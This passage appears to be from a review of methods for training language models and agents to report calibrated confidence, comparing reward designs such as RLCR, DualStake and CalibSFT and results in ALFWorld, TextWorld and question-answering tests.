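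A developer might use a reward like this to offset a forgiving training environment, but the correction would be crude, because how far the reward lowers the model's estimates doesn't depend on how much harder deployment is. The correction would also fade as the model got better at estimating its chances of success in training, since stating exactly those chances still earns the highest expected reward.

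Other rewards favour the wrong number even when the model's estimate of its chances is accurate. In Lee and Lee's method, the model states one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. The reward penalizes a gap between them when the answer is correct, and penalizes confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% for its answer. The method had a lower ECE than RLCR on unfamiliar questions (0.17 against 0.22 for Qwen3-8B), but some of that difference may come from the reward lowering stated confidence rather than from better judgement.

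*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats confidence as a bet. The stated confidence $c$ is added to the reward if the answer is correct and subtracted if it is wrong, so a model with probability $p$ of success has an expected reward of $(2p-1)c$. A model with a 60% chance of success therefore does best to state the highest confidence allowed, 90%, while one with a chance below 50% does best to state the lowest, 10%. Training with this reward still reduced a search agent's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.518 to 0.178 across eight sets of questions. A model that gives low confidence to its doubtful answers can be much better calibrated than one that gives high confidence to everything.

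### Initial habits that training does not remove

A reward can correct only the confidence values that a model states. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three models before any calibration training and found that they stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. The models gave the same few high values even when they were wrong.

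RLCR then reduced the ECE of one of them, Qwen3-8B, but its AUROC didn't improve during training. The model had shifted between a few favourite numbers, which corrected its average without helping it to separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper's explanation is a limit on how fast training can change the use of any one number:

$$\left|\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}\right|\le\pi_i\,\Delta$$

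Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\eta_i$ is the network's internal score for stating number $i$, $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating it, and $\Delta$, which is at most 1, is the gap between the best and worst expected rewards. If the model states 20% once in a thousand responses, the gradient towards stating it more often is at most 0.001.

The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, changes the habit before reinforcement learning starts. The model answers each training question 50 times. As in DCPO, the target confidence for a response combines the success rate on the question with the correctness of that response. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0% or 100%, CalibSFT selects equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model then learns to imitate the target confidences in all the selected responses, but the reasoning only in the correct ones.

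Starting RLCR from this point reduced the ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose by about 2 points on both. The paper doesn't test whether earlier training in a forgiving environment helped form the habit. If it did, moving an agent to a stricter environment later would not necessarily undo the habit.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

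These methods score one confidence against one answer, but an agent working through a long task needs a running estimate of whether the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give this estimate after every action in ALFWorld, a household simulation in which the agent reads descriptions of rooms and types its actions.

In each round of training, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. The program marked every step of an attempt with that attempt's final outcome $Y$ and scored the step's confidence $c$ by $r=1-(c-Y)^2$, plus small bonuses for format and for the spread of the confidences. The training signal for a step was

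$$A=(Y-\bar Y)+(r-\bar r)$$

where the bars are averages over the six attempts. The first part favours actions from successful attempts and the second favours accurate confidence. Hathidara tried four variants, which differed in the spread bonus and in whether successes and failures had equal weight. A control was rewarded only for success and for stating its confidence in the right format. Each variant had a single training run, and all of them faced the same 128 new tasks.

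| Training | Successful attempts | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 47.5% | 0.419 | 0.250 |
| Success and format only | 18.8% | 47.4% | 0.429 | 0.253 |
| Brier reward | 19.4% | 16.1% | 0.115 | 0.052 |
| Equal weights | 19.7% | 16.3% | 0.114 | 0.054 |
| Brier reward, wider spread | 18.9% | 8.5% | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Equal weights, wider spread | 20.3% | 8.2% | 0.053 | 0.047 |

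The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in all four variants, and the agents succeeded about as often as before. The control didn't improve, so the improvement came from the reward for confidence.

### Telling tasks apart and telling attempts apart

Hathidara then asked what the agents had learned. Suppose an agent solves task A in five of six attempts and task B in one of six, and it states 83% throughout every attempt at A and 17% throughout every attempt at B. Its AUROC is 0.83 across all 12 attempts but only 0.5 within either task, because every attempt at the same task gets the same number. The agent cannot tell which attempt at B will succeed. Its estimates would help someone decide whether to give task B to a human, but not when to stop an attempt that is going wrong.

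In ALFWorld, the agents improved mostly at telling which tasks they were likely to complete. When Hathidara compared their average confidence over the first three steps of different tasks, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though the increase was statistically significant for only one variant. Among attempts at the same task, the AUROC started at 0.606 and ended between 0.585 and 0.661, with no reliable improvement. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed attempts, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

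The clearest change came at the first step. In a check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% every time when it always chose its most likely words. After training, the AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, even though the agent had not yet seen the result of any action. It had learned to use the opening description to recognize some of the tasks it would fail. This is consistent with the training signal, because when all six attempts at a task fail, every step is marked as a failure, so training lowers the agent's confidence in that task from the start.

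As with untrained agents, the length of an attempt explained part of the trained agents' apparent ability to predict success. In a test on recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld and from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld, a text adventure game. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored higher, at 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that these two quantities could explain, the trained agents still scored 0.63 and 0.68, so they had learned something beyond step number and output length.

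### Learning the success rate of the training environment

Simply reporting lower confidence explains much of the fall in calibration error. Only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful attempts, because these were much shorter than failed ones. The agent's average confidence was 47.5%, so lowering it could remove most of the error. An agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of $0.057\times0.943=0.054$.

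The trained agents hardly beat a constant estimate. Across the training runs, between 4.6% and 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so always estimating that rate would have given a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The four trained agents scored in the same range. In the first three steps, where about 19% to 20% of steps led to success, they did slightly better, scoring between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with about 0.15 to 0.16 for a constant estimate. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the drop in ECE and Brier score came from learning the base rate, and treats the ranking of tasks as the real evidence of foresight.

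ALFWorld happened to be hard for this agent, so learning its success rate there lowered the agent's estimates. In a forgiving version of ALFWorld, the same reward would teach the agent to expect a high success rate, and its estimates would be very well calibrated on new tasks from that version. In deployment, they could then be far too high, like those of the agent with the warning message. A reward for calibration corrects the agent's estimate of its success in training but gives no information about how much harder deployment will be.

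Being able to tell kinds of task apart partly protects an agent from overestimating its success, depending on why deployment is harder. Suppose training has equal numbers of two kinds of task, and the agent solves 60% of the first kind and 10% of the second. If deployment has only the second kind, an agent that recognizes it will correctly state a 10% chance of success. But if the mix stays the same and jammed doors, which the agent never met in training, halve its success at both kinds, it will still state 35% on average while succeeding 17.5% of the time.

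Hathidara's test in a second environment, live TextWorld, doesn't settle which of these would happen, because he trained a fresh agent there. The agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 26.2%. It also got better at telling in the first few steps which attempts would succeed, but a control without the confidence reward did about as well, so the cause is unclear. This kind of test shows whether the method works in a new environment, but finding out whether an agent's estimates carry over requires moving a trained agent there without any further training.

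### Moving to other tasks without retraining

Several of the question-answering studies did change their models in this way. The table shows their results for RLCR, with correctness-only training in the last column for comparison. Xu and colleagues' model could search Wikipedia, while the others had no tools.

| Study | Model and training questions | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: ECE | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: ECE | Unfamiliar: ECE, correctness only |
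|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 73% | 0.10 | 51% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, Big-Math | 55% | 0.22 | 46% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, Big-Math | 66% | 0.16 | 51% | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 65% | 0.14 | 44% | 0.31 | 0.52 |
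| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B with search, NQ and HotpotQA | 42% | 0.08 | 35% | 0.22 | 0.54 |

RLCR's benefit partly carries over to unfamiliar questions, where its calibration error was 40% to 60% lower than that of correctness-only training. AUROC was also higher in all six cases, so the improvement didn't come only from lowering confidence overall. But RLCR's calibration error was larger on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones in five of the six cases. In the exception, Lee and Lee's familiar tests included hard competition problems. Damani and colleagues found an ECE of 0.10 with the same model and training collection on mathematics tests without those problems, so difficulty alone may account for much of the 0.22 ECE on Lee and Lee's tests.

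Unfamiliar questions differ from the training questions in subject as well as difficulty, whereas Ma and colleagues' mathematics tests come closer to changing only the difficulty. Between MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME, the RLCR model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 32.8%, and its ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.224. These figures imply that its average confidence fell by at least 30 points, from at least 85% to at most 55%, while its accuracy fell by 57 points. The correctness-trained model's accuracy fell by 48 points, but its confidence fell by only about 7 if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. Training for calibration had made the model's confidence respond much more strongly to difficulty, but still not strongly enough to match the fall in accuracy.

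The same method and model did less well in another comparison. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that the RLCR model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, another set of mathematics problems, than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Perhaps AIME problems look hard and MinervaMath problems don't, in which case calibration would carry over best when the difficulty is easy to see. Changing the starting habits also helped on MinervaMath, where CalibSFT reduced DCPO's ECE from 0.29 to 0.09.

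Of these models, the search agents that Xu and colleagues tested are the most like deployed agents. After RLCR training on NQ and HotpotQA, their agent had an ECE of 0.099 on NQ and 0.064 on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, it answered only 10.3% correctly and its ECE was 0.337. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar set, its ECE was 0.320, even though it answered 36.4% correctly, close to its 40.0% on HotpotQA. Calibration can therefore fail on new questions that are barely harder. The betting reward gave more even calibration, with an ECE of 0.201 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.180 on MuSiQue, but it did worse than RLCR on the two training sets.

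Xu and colleagues also found that four models without calibration training stated better-calibrated confidence after their last search than after their answer. When the researchers altered the network's activity at each point, the earlier confidence affected the later one much more than the answer did, so the later estimate seems to have mostly repeated the earlier one.

Only the questions changed in these tests, and the search engine worked as reliably as it had in training. Xuan and colleagues did change the tool, but their live web search made the questions easier to answer. For agents that trained with dependable tools and will work with unreliable ones, a closer test would keep the same questions, make the search engine fail at random, and check whether the agent's confidence falls as far as its accuracy.
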